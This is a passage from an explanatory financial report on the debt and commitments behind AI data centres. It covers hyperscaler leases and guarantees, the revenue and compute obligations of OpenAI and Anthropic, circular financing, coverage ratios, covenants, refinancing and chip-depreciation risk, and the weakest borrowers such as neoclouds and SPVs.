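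The obligations fall due at different times. Companies usually pay for chips within a few years of ordering them, while rent on a data centre can continue for 20 years. Press accounts of the estimate give no timetable for the payments, so it is impossible to tell from the total whether the hyperscalers will have enough cash in 2027 or 2028.

The Fed's November report included a section on borrowing for data centres for the first time, covering the Bank's original five hyperscalers plus the chip designers Broadcom and Nvidia. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that the seven companies had signed but that had not yet started. It also counted more than $2 trillion in residual value guarantees and *take-or-pay* contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it takes delivery.

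The Fed did not publish figures for each company. Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, tried to reconstruct them from the companies' filings for dates close to 30 June 2026.

| Promise | Amount | When the company pays | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases yet to start | $1.14 trillion | Over the life of the lease, once the site is ready | Use of the site |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | On delivery or on agreed dates | Chips, electricity, content and other supplies |
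| Guarantees and backstops | $115 billion | Only if a set event occurs, such as a tenant's default | Help in getting a project built, sometimes a fee |

These add up to $3.18 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors read the Fed's chart as showing about $3.07 trillion, so the reconstruction is within 4% of that figure. This supports the overall total, but the split between purchase contracts and guarantees is less certain because the Fed did not say exactly what it counted in that group.

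The Bank's $4 trillion estimate is higher than these numbers imply for its original five companies. Without Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts and both chip designers' guarantees, the promises total about $2.9 trillion. Adding the $800 billion of debt that Barr expected the seven companies to owe by the end of the year gives roughly $3.7 trillion, though some of that debt belongs to Nvidia and Broadcom. The remaining difference of at least $300 billion could come from SpaceX, contracts signed after June, or a wider definition that also includes leases already under way.

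### How much the companies may actually pay

The $4 trillion is neither a forecast of losses nor the amount that hyperscalers owe today. A bond issuer has received cash and must repay it. A company that has ordered chips owes the price when the supplier delivers them, and then has chips to use. A company that has guaranteed someone else's rent may never have to pay anything.

Guarantees, the most alarming of these promises, are also the smallest, at about 4% of the $3.18 trillion. The guarantors would pay the full capped amount only if every tenant or project covered failed as badly as the contracts allow. For example, if Meta had a 5% chance of paying half of its $28 billion cap, the expected cost would be $700 million.

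Most of the total is the companies' own rent and orders. Microsoft has $329.1 billion of leases yet to start, and Alphabet has $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts. The content contracts and the debts that the hyperscalers took on for other parts of their business have little to do with AI.

Adding up payments at face value also overstates the value of distant ones. A company that promises to pay $10 billion a year for 20 years has promised $200 billion in all, worth about $125 billion today at a 5% discount rate. The Fed did not discount its figures and warned that they are "not directly comparable" with debt, Lichtenberg notes.

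Some of the $4 trillion is also included in forecasts of capital spending. When a hyperscaler orders chips for 2028, the order is both a purchase commitment and part of the capital spending that analysts forecast for that year, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Totals that include suppliers can also double-count. If Nvidia orders parts for chips that Microsoft has already agreed to buy, a simple sum includes both orders, even though Microsoft's payment for the chips would cover the cost of the parts.

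Companies can sometimes reduce their commitments. A tenant with too much space may sublet it, and a supplier may let a good customer delay an order or pay a fee to cancel it. This is easiest when only one company is changing its plans. If several hyperscalers cut back together, there will be few subtenants, and suppliers that have borrowed against the orders may be unable to release their customers. A concession to a hyperscaler can also leave a developer unable to repay its lenders.

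The $4 trillion estimate may also understate the risk from AI financing. If Faisal's list is right, the Bank's total leaves out Nvidia, whose $105 billion guarantee in Ohio is almost as large as all the guarantees in the June reconstruction combined. Including that guarantee would raise the seven companies' guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of their promises. The Bank's total also leaves out developers' debts and the rent OpenAI owes under its own contracts.

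The Fed's interpretation seems about right. The Fed said that the largest technology companies could absorb losses in a downturn through these connections, and that their exposure might be much larger than their balance sheets suggest. A company that has given a guarantee can lose money on a data centre it does not own or use. A total built on maximum payments helps to show how far such losses could spread, but gives little indication of how likely they are. Nvidia, for instance, would have to pay in Ohio only if the tenant failed to pay its rent.

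### Why lenders need to see the connections

A lender usually limits how much it can lose on any one company, but it can enforce that limit only if it knows which of its loans rely on that company's promises, such as leases and guarantees.

Suppose an insurer with £20 billion of investments limits its exposure to any one company to 1%, or £200 million. It owns £150 million of Meta's bonds, which is within the limit. It also owns £100 million of bonds from an SPV whose only tenant is Meta, and has put £400 million into a private credit fund, which has lent 15% of its money against contracts with Meta. The fund adds £60 million of exposure, bringing the insurer's total to £310 million.

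The insurer may not notice, because its records may list the SPV as a property company and the fund as a broad mix of corporate loans. Each investment may look reasonable to the person who approved it. The fund's manager knows what the fund owns but not what else the insurer has bought.

An insurer that worked out the £310 million would still not know its likely loss, because the three investments can lose money for different reasons. If Meta remained profitable but left a campus, the SPV's bonds might fall while Meta's ordinary bonds were almost unaffected. All three could fall together if Meta ran into serious financial trouble. The insurer therefore needs to know each contract's terms, including when a guarantee pays, how much it covers and when it expires.

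The Bank of England said that complex structures and circular financing can make it harder to identify concentrations of risk. In another passage of the November report, quoted by Morningstar, the Bank said that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies could pay their future liabilities. A lender considering a ten-year hyperscaler bond has to estimate what other claims the company may face over that period.

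Lenders can also pass on risk after making a loan. Faisal cites reports that Citi and JPMorgan have been offering portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA may pay others to take on the risk of roughly €500 million of its lending to data centres. Such deals can make an individual bank safer, but they also mean that the bank that arranged a loan may not be the one that loses money if the borrower defaults.

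Poor information matters most once prices start to fall. Investors who know they have little exposure to a troubled company can keep their other investments, but those who are unsure of their exposure may sell anything that looks similar. Lichtenberg reports Barr's warning that opacity can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

### What companies disclose

Much of this information is public but scattered. US accounting rules require listed companies to describe significant leases that have not yet started. They must also disclose the most they could have to pay under their guarantees, and their maximum exposure to SPVs in which they have an important interest but not control. Cape Fear Advisors could rebuild the Fed's total because the companies had published most of what it needed.

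Cape Fear Advisors report that the maximum exposure Meta states in its filing for the Louisiana campus includes both the rent and the guarantee. Adding them is reasonable because Meta could owe rent for the years it stays and then a further payment if it leaves and the campus has lost value. Alphabet discloses $43.8 billion of credit backstops for data-centre SPVs. Investors who read the notes to the accounts can therefore find obligations that the balance sheet does not show.

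Comparing companies is harder. Until 2021, US securities rules required most large listed companies to publish a table of their contractual obligations, grouped by when they fell due. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, dropped the requirement, and companies now describe their important cash needs in their own way. They still publish a yearly schedule for leases that have started, but much of the growth has been in leases that have not yet started.

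The categories also differ. Alphabet's $707 billion covers chips, electricity and content, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of it depends on AI. Cape Fear Advisors chose to count Alphabet's backstops as guarantees. Without them, guarantees would have made up 2.3% of the total instead of about 4%.

Quarterly filings can miss large changes for weeks. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee on 17 August, seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart. An investor relying on the June figures would have seen $3.5 billion of guarantees at Nvidia, when the company could by then be liable for 30 times as much.

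The SPVs often disclose less than their tenants. Many sell their debt privately to large institutions and do not have to publish accounts. Their lenders receive detailed documents about their own deal, including the lease and any guarantee, but have no right to see the documents for other projects that depend on the same tenant. The tenant's filings do not list who has lent to each project. A regulator that wanted to know how much a particular insurer or pension fund could lose if Meta left a campus would therefore have to collect that information from the lenders and the funds they invest in.

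## Where the revenue is meant to come from

Lenders who finance a data centre rely on its tenant's rent, and many tenants rely on customers of their own. Much of the borrowing therefore depends on a forecast of what people and businesses will pay to use AI.

### From the customer to the lender

In a hypothetical example, businesses pay $100 million of that spending over one year to an AI developer, a company that trains models and sells access to them. The developer rents computing power from a cloud provider. The cloud provider rents its building from a data-centre owner that borrowed to construct it.

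| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Length of the payer's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI developer | $100 million | A month to a few years |
| AI developer | Cloud provider | $60 million | Several years |
| Cloud provider | Data-centre owner | $15 million | 4 to 20 years |
| Data-centre owner | Lenders | $10 million | Often more than 10 years |

Each company uses the money it doesn't pass on to pay its other costs, such as staff, chips and electricity, and keeps anything left as profit. The businesses can stop paying soonest, and the lenders have to wait longest to be repaid.

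The AI developer forecasts its sales and orders enough computing power to serve them. The cloud provider counts that order as future revenue and leases a building, and the building's owner shows the lease to lenders. The cloud provider, the owner and the lenders all have signed contracts, but they may all be relying on the developer's sales forecast.

The developer, the cloud provider and the data-centre owner report $175 million of revenue between them, although the businesses paid only $100 million. Adding up "AI revenue" across the industry therefore counts some of the money more than once.

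Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to the investment firm InterCapital, citing SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus. The payments could reach $45 billion, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would presumably still owe rent on the AI chips it leases.

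Some AI spending earns revenue more directly. Meta and Alphabet use much of their computing power for their own advertising and search businesses, and Microsoft sells AI features inside its office software. These companies can pay data-centre rent out of profits that depend little on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even so, a few companies have great influence over the rest. The Bank of England pointed out in July 2026 that spending by the five hyperscalers provides revenue for chipmakers, hardware suppliers and data-centre companies. AI developers need the hyperscalers' capacity to serve their users. The Bank concluded that one piece of bad news could lower earnings forecasts for many AI businesses at once.

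### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic buy enormous amounts of computing power and have no older business, such as advertising or cloud services, to pay for it. Anthropic published detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Outsiders know OpenAI's finances mainly from press reports and its own statements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
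| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion at the end of November 2026 | About $81 billion at the end of October 2026 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion, or $10.9 billion after adjustments | $0.6 billion |
| Computing | Plans to spend about $600 billion by 2030, as of February 2026 | $900.9 billion of commitments to 2045, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |

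Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year if its recent sales continued. OpenAI's figure is partly a forecast, because the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of what customers will pay for usage (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as it had been two months earlier. Landymore cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a source said this was 20% below the company's hopes, implying a target of a little over $60 billion. Sources blamed a disappointing launch of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and said customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that the technology was at a very early commercial stage and that its advertising business was growing rapidly.

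Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) gives $10.9 billion, which leaves out some costs. On either figure, OpenAI spent more than $2 for every $1 it earned.

OpenAI's computing plans are less clear. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The smaller figure is for planned spending over a shorter period, so it does not prove that OpenAI cancelled any contracts. Spending $600 billion evenly over five years would still mean $120 billion a year, more than twice the company's current annualised revenue.

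Anthropic is much closer to covering its own costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost $5 billion according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

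Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly because of a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are debts that holders can exchange for shares. That rise counts as an expense in the accounts, but Anthropic did not pay it in cash. Excluding share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations, the company made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

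Anthropic's compute commitments are large even for a company growing this fast. Its filing of 10 November puts them at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is 87% of the $81 billion annualised revenue that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites from the same filing.

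Anthropic's computing bills grow after September 2027. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in computing costs before the end of 2030, and about $381 billion of that falls in the last 39 months, or $117 billion a year. At October's level of sales, it could not pay for that computing power, let alone its staff, without using savings or raising new money.

Anthropic's commitments range from about $680 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on what is included. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion came from agreements with termination rights or with conditions that must be met before they start, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the same total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

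Anthropic can also draw on money from investors. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Landymore reports that it raised another $81 billion in November by selling shares. Together these would cover about three times its commitments for the next 12 months. OpenAI is in a weaker position and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to the *Financial Times*.

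The two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable. Suppose a business pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The developer may record $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, or only $80 of revenue, depending on which company the accounting rules treat as the seller. Anthropic records the full price. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue in September used the same method, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). If both companies' revenues are measured the same way, the gap between them is smaller than the gap between $50 billion and $81 billion.

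### How circular financing works

Not all of a supplier's sales are funded by paying users. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer for shares, and the developer spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The table shows what each company records, in billions of dollars.

| | Chipmaker | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the investment | −10 | +10 |
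| Cash from the chip sale | +10 | −10 |
| Cost of making the chips | −4 | 0 |
| Change in cash | −4 | 0 |
| Revenue | 10 | 0 |
| New asset | Shares worth 10 | Chips worth 10 |

The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit before its other costs, although no money came from outside the two companies and the chipmaker has $4 billion less cash than before. Accounting rules generally allow this if the chipmaker paid a fair price for the shares. The developer has no revenue yet, and it will record a cost of $2 billion a year if the chips last five years.

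Suppose the developer also raises $30 billion from pension funds and earns $5 billion from users, then spends the whole $45 billion on chips. Outsiders have supplied $35 billion of the chipmaker's sales, so most of the money is no longer circular. But only the $5 billion from users is evidence that anyone wants to pay for AI, because the pension funds bought shares in the hope that users will pay later.

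Such a deal is not necessarily improper. The chipmaker owns a stake in the developer, and its investment can help a good customer get started. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its stake. In July, the Bank was concerned that AI companies' revenue forecasts may include sales that depend on these arrangements.

In the best-known example, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent in September 2025 under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That November, Nvidia told its shareholders that it might never sign a final contract. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round.

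Nvidia has since taken on a different kind of risk by guaranteeing OpenAI's rent at the Ohio campus. A shareholder can lose only what it invested. Under the guarantee, Nvidia pays nothing at first but could owe a large sum just when an important customer is in trouble and buying fewer chips.

Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon and Google, which both invest in it and supply it with computing power. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that the investments raise questions about conflicts of interest. InterCapital put Anthropic's agreements for computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX at about $145 billion. Excluding the SpaceX contract leaves about $100 billion for Amazon and Google.

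These investments may help Anthropic pay its bills, but its revenue, which reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, came from sales to customers. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of every company in the industry, and the ECB wrote in November that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

### Evidence of demand

Revenue from users is the best evidence of demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and had risen by 72% by the end of October. Some customers may have chosen Anthropic's models over GPT-6.2, so OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn does not by itself show that demand for AI has stalled.

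Landlords and lenders have contracts with particular companies, so Anthropic's success does little to protect a lender whose building depends on OpenAI's rent.

Usage can also grow faster than revenue. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen without them. If competition forces prices down further, data centres could run at full capacity and still earn less than their owners expected.

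Developers currently want more computing power than they can easily get. According to Anthropic's filing, short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. In July the Bank noted shortages of AI chips and continuing demand for older ones. This is good evidence that the industry has not already built too much. It is weaker evidence of demand from final customers, because developers also use computing power to train new models, which bring in no revenue until developers can sell them.

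Cloud providers' order backlogs have the same weakness. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of signed commercial orders that it had yet to fulfil, and said that about 45% came from OpenAI. That is roughly $280 billion from one customer that was losing money. An analyst might count the same contract as evidence of demand for Microsoft and as a worrying commitment for OpenAI.

Chip sales are further still from the final customer. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $216 billion, about 90% of it from data centres. Revenue in the final quarter was $68 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. These sales show that companies were spending heavily on capacity. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers the chips, whether the buyer paid with advertising profits, a loan or an investor's money. It may be years before anyone knows whether enough users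 will pay for what the chips produce.

Business surveys measure AI use more directly. *The state of AI in 2025* (McKinsey, 2025) found that 88% of respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 39% reported any effect on the whole organisation's operating profit, and most of those said the effect was small. At about the same time, a US Census Bureau survey that includes many small firms found that fewer than one in five businesses used AI.

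These surveys are about a year old, and AI has improved since. They suggest that many businesses were still trying out AI and had made little profit from it. Some will spend far more once they see results, while others may cancel, which they can do quickly while they are still experimenting.

### Why the Bank thinks revenue could fall short

In its July report, the Bank listed assumptions that could be wrong in the earnings forecasts for AI companies. One is that the companies can build enough capacity. Data centres need logic and memory chips, networking equipment, cooling systems, electricity and water, and chip production needs silicon wafers and specialised machines. A few companies make many of these products, and chip production is concentrated in East Asia, so one disruption there could delay projects in many countries.

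The Bank also said that too few electricity grid connections and a lack of workers could limit construction. Anthropic faced a milder shortage in its third quarter and kept selling, but the extra capacity was expensive enough to contribute to an operating loss.

High running costs could put customers off. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and developers often charge businesses by the token. Planning and carrying out a long task uses far more tokens than answering a simple question. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a short answer of 2,000 tokens costs one cent, while a long task that uses 2 million costs $10. A business would pay $10 to save $50 of an employee's time, but not to save $8.

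Lower prices would win over more of these customers, but the developer would earn less from each task. Its revenue would rise only if usage grew enough to more than offset the lower price. If the price halved, customers would need to use more than twice as many tokens.

The Bank also expects some businesses to adopt AI slowly even if it works well and is affordable. They may want to see reliable productivity gains before they use it widely, so AI may be able to do a job long before anyone pays for it. A developer that has promised to pay for computing power from 2028 may not be able to wait until 2031 for customers to start paying.

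Finally, the forecasts assume that lenders and investors will keep providing money. If they stop, companies may be unable to finish the data centres their future sales depend on. Lower sales forecasts would then give lenders and investors another reason to hold back. Circular financing could make this worse, because a supplier in difficulty might invest less in its customers, who would then buy less from it.

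The four problems can occur together, but they need different remedies. More power stations would help a developer that has to turn customers away, but not one whose customers find AI too expensive.

### The case that demand will catch up

The most persuasive argument for the spending is based on how quickly sales have grown. If Anthropic can afford to spend 60% of its revenue on the computing power it has already ordered, it would need about $195 billion of annual revenue to pay an average of $117 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030. That is 2.4 times its annualised revenue in October, which was 1.7 times the figure for May.

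More capacity might also help Anthropic make more profit on each sale. It expects to replace expensive short-term computing power with cheaper long-term supply as new data centres open. The commitments are partly an attempt to reduce costs, though they look alarmingly large compared with today's revenue.

AI is also becoming useful for more kinds of work. In July the Bank cited an estimate by METR, an independent research organisation, that the latest models could complete half of a set of software tasks that would each take a human expert 16 hours. METR had estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every four months. A system that can reliably do two days' work is worth much more to an employer than one that only answers questions, so businesses that saw little profit from earlier models may pay for newer ones.

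Lenders also have some protection while computing capacity is scarce, because a landlord who loses one AI company may find another to take the space. The commitments are spread over many years as well, and about half of Anthropic's fall after 2030.

The weak point in this argument is that growth can change quickly. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then barely changed in the next two months. A company that had ordered computing power expecting such growth to continue would already be behind its plan.

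Investors have nevertheless assumed several more years of rapid growth. When Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that the price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year from its October level. The price also required a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, of 40% to 50%, and PitchBook estimated that the margin was already about 44%. At Anthropic's share sale in November, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

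## How a revenue shortfall becomes a missed payment

A data centre can make a profit before interest and still fail to pay its lenders. Lenders therefore look at the *debt service coverage ratio*, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. At a ratio of 1, the borrower has exactly enough cash to make its payments, and a higher ratio gives it a margin for bad years.

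### How quickly the cushion disappears

In an invented example, a data centre owes $8 billion and must repay it at 7% interest in ten equal yearly instalments of about $1.14 billion. It earns $2 billion a year and has fixed costs of $0.5 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion to pay its lenders. The ratio of that cash to the yearly instalment is 1.32.

Because the costs are fixed, a 20% fall in revenue, to $1.6 billion, would cut the cash available by 27%, to $1.1 billion. The ratio would fall to 0.97, and the owner would be about $39 million short of the full instalment.

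A gap that small need not cause a missed payment. Many project loans require the borrower to keep a reserve, often about six months of payments, or $570 million here. That reserve would cover a shortfall of $39 million a year for the rest of the loan. But if revenue fell by 40%, the gap would be $439 million a year and the reserve would run out in about 16 months.

The lenders could also spread repayment of the $8 billion over 15 years, which would cut the yearly payment to about $880 million and raise the ratio to 1.25, even after the 20% fall in revenue. They would agree to this only if they expected the data centre to be earning money in year 15.

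Revenue seldom falls as smoothly as in the example. A building with ten tenants paying equal rent loses 20% of its income when two leave, while one with a single tenant may collect full rent until the lease ends and then receive none.

### Covenants

A *covenant* is a borrower's promise in a loan agreement about its conduct or financial health. It lets lenders act before the borrower runs out of money. Suppose the agreement in the example bars the owner from taking cash out of the project if the ratio is below 1.20, and treats a ratio below 1.10 as a default.

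| Fall in revenue | Cash available | Coverage ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | 1.32 | Owner may take out spare cash |
| 10% | $1.3 billion | 1.14 | Spare cash stays in the project |
| 15% | $1.2 billion | 1.05 | Lenders may declare a default |
| 20% | $1.1 billion | 0.97 | Owner cannot pay in full |

The lenders could declare a default once revenue had fallen by about 12%, although the data centre could pay every instalment until the fall reached 18%.

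After a default, lenders may *accelerate* the loan, which means demanding immediate repayment of the whole $8 billion. If the owner cannot pay, they may take over the building and equipment, then sell them or hire someone else to run them. More often they agree to overlook the default in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or more money from the owner, because a forced sale could bring in less than the data centre would earn. They may also withhold any part of the loan that the owner has not yet drawn, which is especially harmful to a half-finished project.

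Many loan agreements contain a *cross-default* clause, which lets a lender declare a default because the borrower has defaulted on a loan from another lender. A company can limit this risk by financing each data centre separately, with lenders who have no claim on the rest of the business.

Bondholders usually have weaker rights. High-yield bonds tend to restrict particular actions, such as borrowing more or paying large dividends, and investment-grade bonds restrict even less. Bondholders may have to wait until the company misses a payment before they can act. That gives the company more time to recover, but it may also spend its remaining cash in the meantime.

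Banks have been asking AI borrowers for more protection. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a November Reuters report, describes tougher cash-flow tests and tighter terms, even for some loans that hyperscalers guarantee.

### When a loan falls due

A company is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. It can still fail if a large debt falls due when nobody will lend it the money to repay.

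Suppose the owner of the data centre pays the same instalments of $1.14 billion, but the loan ends after five years instead of ten. The owner then owes the remaining $4.7 billion all at once. Although revenue has met every forecast and the ratio has stayed at 1.32, the owner has only $1.5 billion of cash a year, so it has to refinance.

If new lenders offer another five years at 7%, the payments do not change. If they want 15%, the yearly payment rises to $1.39 billion and the ratio falls to 1.08. Cautious lenders might refuse to go below 1.25. They would then lend only about $4 billion, and the owner would have to find the other $650 million. If no one will lend at all, the owner defaults even though its tenant has paid every bill.

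Some recent deals carry this risk. *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*, an article by 董 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes chip-owning SPVs that have leases of 15 to 19 years but much shorter bank loans. In effect, their backers are betting that Oracle and similar companies can refinance between 2028 and 2032 at the credit spreads of October 2026.

Spreads can change a lot in far less time than that. In June 2026 the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave will use, compared with 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). By November 2026, companies similar to CoreWeave were shelving bond sales, The Culled Criterion reported. A borrower that could have refinanced a maturing loan in June might have found no willing lenders five months later.

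In December 2025, the Bank of England said that more of UK companies' debt in leveraged loans and private credit was short-term and would need refinancing within a few years. This left those borrowers more exposed if lenders became nervous. AI companies that have issued long-dated bonds have more time before they must refinance.

### Chips and buildings that age faster than the debt

Most AI debt so far has run for more than ten years and has paid for buildings and their facilities. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that even the buildings could quickly become outdated if they cannot support the latest chips, which may need more power and cooling than the designers planned for. An outdated data centre earns less rent and is worth less as *collateral*, the property a lender can take and sell if the borrower defaults.

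Chips make the mismatch worse. In the next example, a company borrows the same $8 billion over ten years to buy $10 billion of chips. Their resale value falls evenly over their useful life, which could be ten, six or four years. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of year | Debt left | Chips, ten-year life | Chips, six-year life | Chips, four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
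| 3 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0 |

If the chips have a six-year life, they are worth less than the debt by the end of the second year. The lender loses nothing while the customer keeps paying, because the instalments come from revenue, not from selling chips. But if the customer leaves in year 3, the lender can recover at most $5 billion of the $6.1 billion it is owed.

If the lender insisted on full repayment within five years, the yearly payment would be $1.95 billion. A business with $1.5 billion of cash could not afford that. It would need revenue of about $3.1 billion, instead of $2 billion, to have the same cushion as before. A shorter loan protects the lender's collateral but makes a missed payment more likely.

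This dilemma will matter more if chips need the $2 trillion or more of funding that JP Morgan has estimated over five years.

The Bank described the evidence on how long current chips will be useful as mixed. Shortages and continuing demand for older chips suggest longer lives, while rapid innovation and efficiency gains could shorten them. Large companies have drawn different conclusions in their accounts. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half.

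A chip's useful life can end while the chip still works. Suppose it costs $1 in electricity and other running expenses to do a job on an old chip, and customers pay $1.50 for that job. If newer chips bring the price down to 80 cents, the owner loses 20 cents each time the old chip does the job.

The strongest evidence that chips have long useful lives is that buyers still pay for older ones, but they are buying during a shortage. A lender would most likely need to sell chips after AI revenue had fallen short, when other owners might be selling too, so today's resale prices are a poor guide to what the chips would fetch in a default. As the Bank said, whether lenders, owners or tenants bear that risk depends on the terms of each debt agreement.

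### Which borrowers look weakest

The Bank's November report noted wider credit spreads among lower-rated AI borrowers, according to EconoTimes. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) relays a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds that measured the change over the three months to early December.

| Issuer | Median rise in credit spread |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 178 basis points |
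| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |

These figures are increases in spreads, so they can't be used to rank the borrowers by risk. Oracle's spreads rose the most, but they started from the low level that investors accept from a large investment-grade company. The analysis also covers only bonds due between 2029 and 2033, and leaves out private loans. Together with the borrowers' finances and the price of insuring their debt, it supports a rough ranking in which specialist cloud companies are the most fragile, followed by single-project SPVs, Oracle and then the cash-rich hyperscalers.

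### Specialist cloud companies

Specialist cloud companies, or *neoclouds*, borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. They have little other income, so a fall in the price of computing power affects almost everything they sell.

CoreWeave, the best-known example, makes a loss and reported total debt of $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reports that by mid-October the data company LSEG put the figure at nearly $50 billion. LSEG's figure is more recent and may also include more kinds of debt.

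Customer contracts protect many of CoreWeave's lenders, as with the loan backed by Meta's contract. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of the company's debt costs about 7%, but buyers were asking for 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds, which help pay for the next data centres.

Lenders with a claim on a specific contract are paid before the parent company's ordinary bondholders. Suppose a contract brings in $1 billion a year, running costs are $300 million and the contract's lenders are due $600 million. The remaining $100 million goes to the parent, which uses it to pay its bondholders. If running costs rise by $80 million, the contract's lenders are still paid in full, but the money left for the parent falls by 80%, to $20 million.

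Investors' view of the ordinary bonds has changed quickly. In April, CoreWeave had enough buyers to enlarge a bond offering, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The bonds it issued in June yielded 9.675% at first and about 15% by the week ending 16 October. The average high-yield bond then yielded 8.41%, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). In the same week, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost more than 1,000 basis points a year, or over $10 for every $100 of bonds.

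The higher interest rate affects CoreWeave only when it needs new money. At 15% instead of 9.675%, each extra $1 billion of debt costs $53 million more a year, which could make a worthwhile data centre unprofitable. CoreWeave might therefore have to stop growing well before it missed a payment. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reports that analysts thought heavily indebted neoclouds had other ways to raise money. The Korean company's share sale was poorly received, which suggests that at least one of those ways had become harder.

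### Single-project SPVs

An SPV's lenders can rely on the lease, any guarantee and their claim on the building, and they can use covenants to keep cash inside the project. But the SPV has no other business to bring in money in a bad year.

Before the tenant moves in, the SPV has no revenue, so a delay can do as much harm as weak demand. An SPV that owes $8 billion at 7% runs up about $47 million of interest for each month the first rent payment is late. Lenders usually set aside money for interest during construction, but only enough to cover the expected construction time plus some margin.

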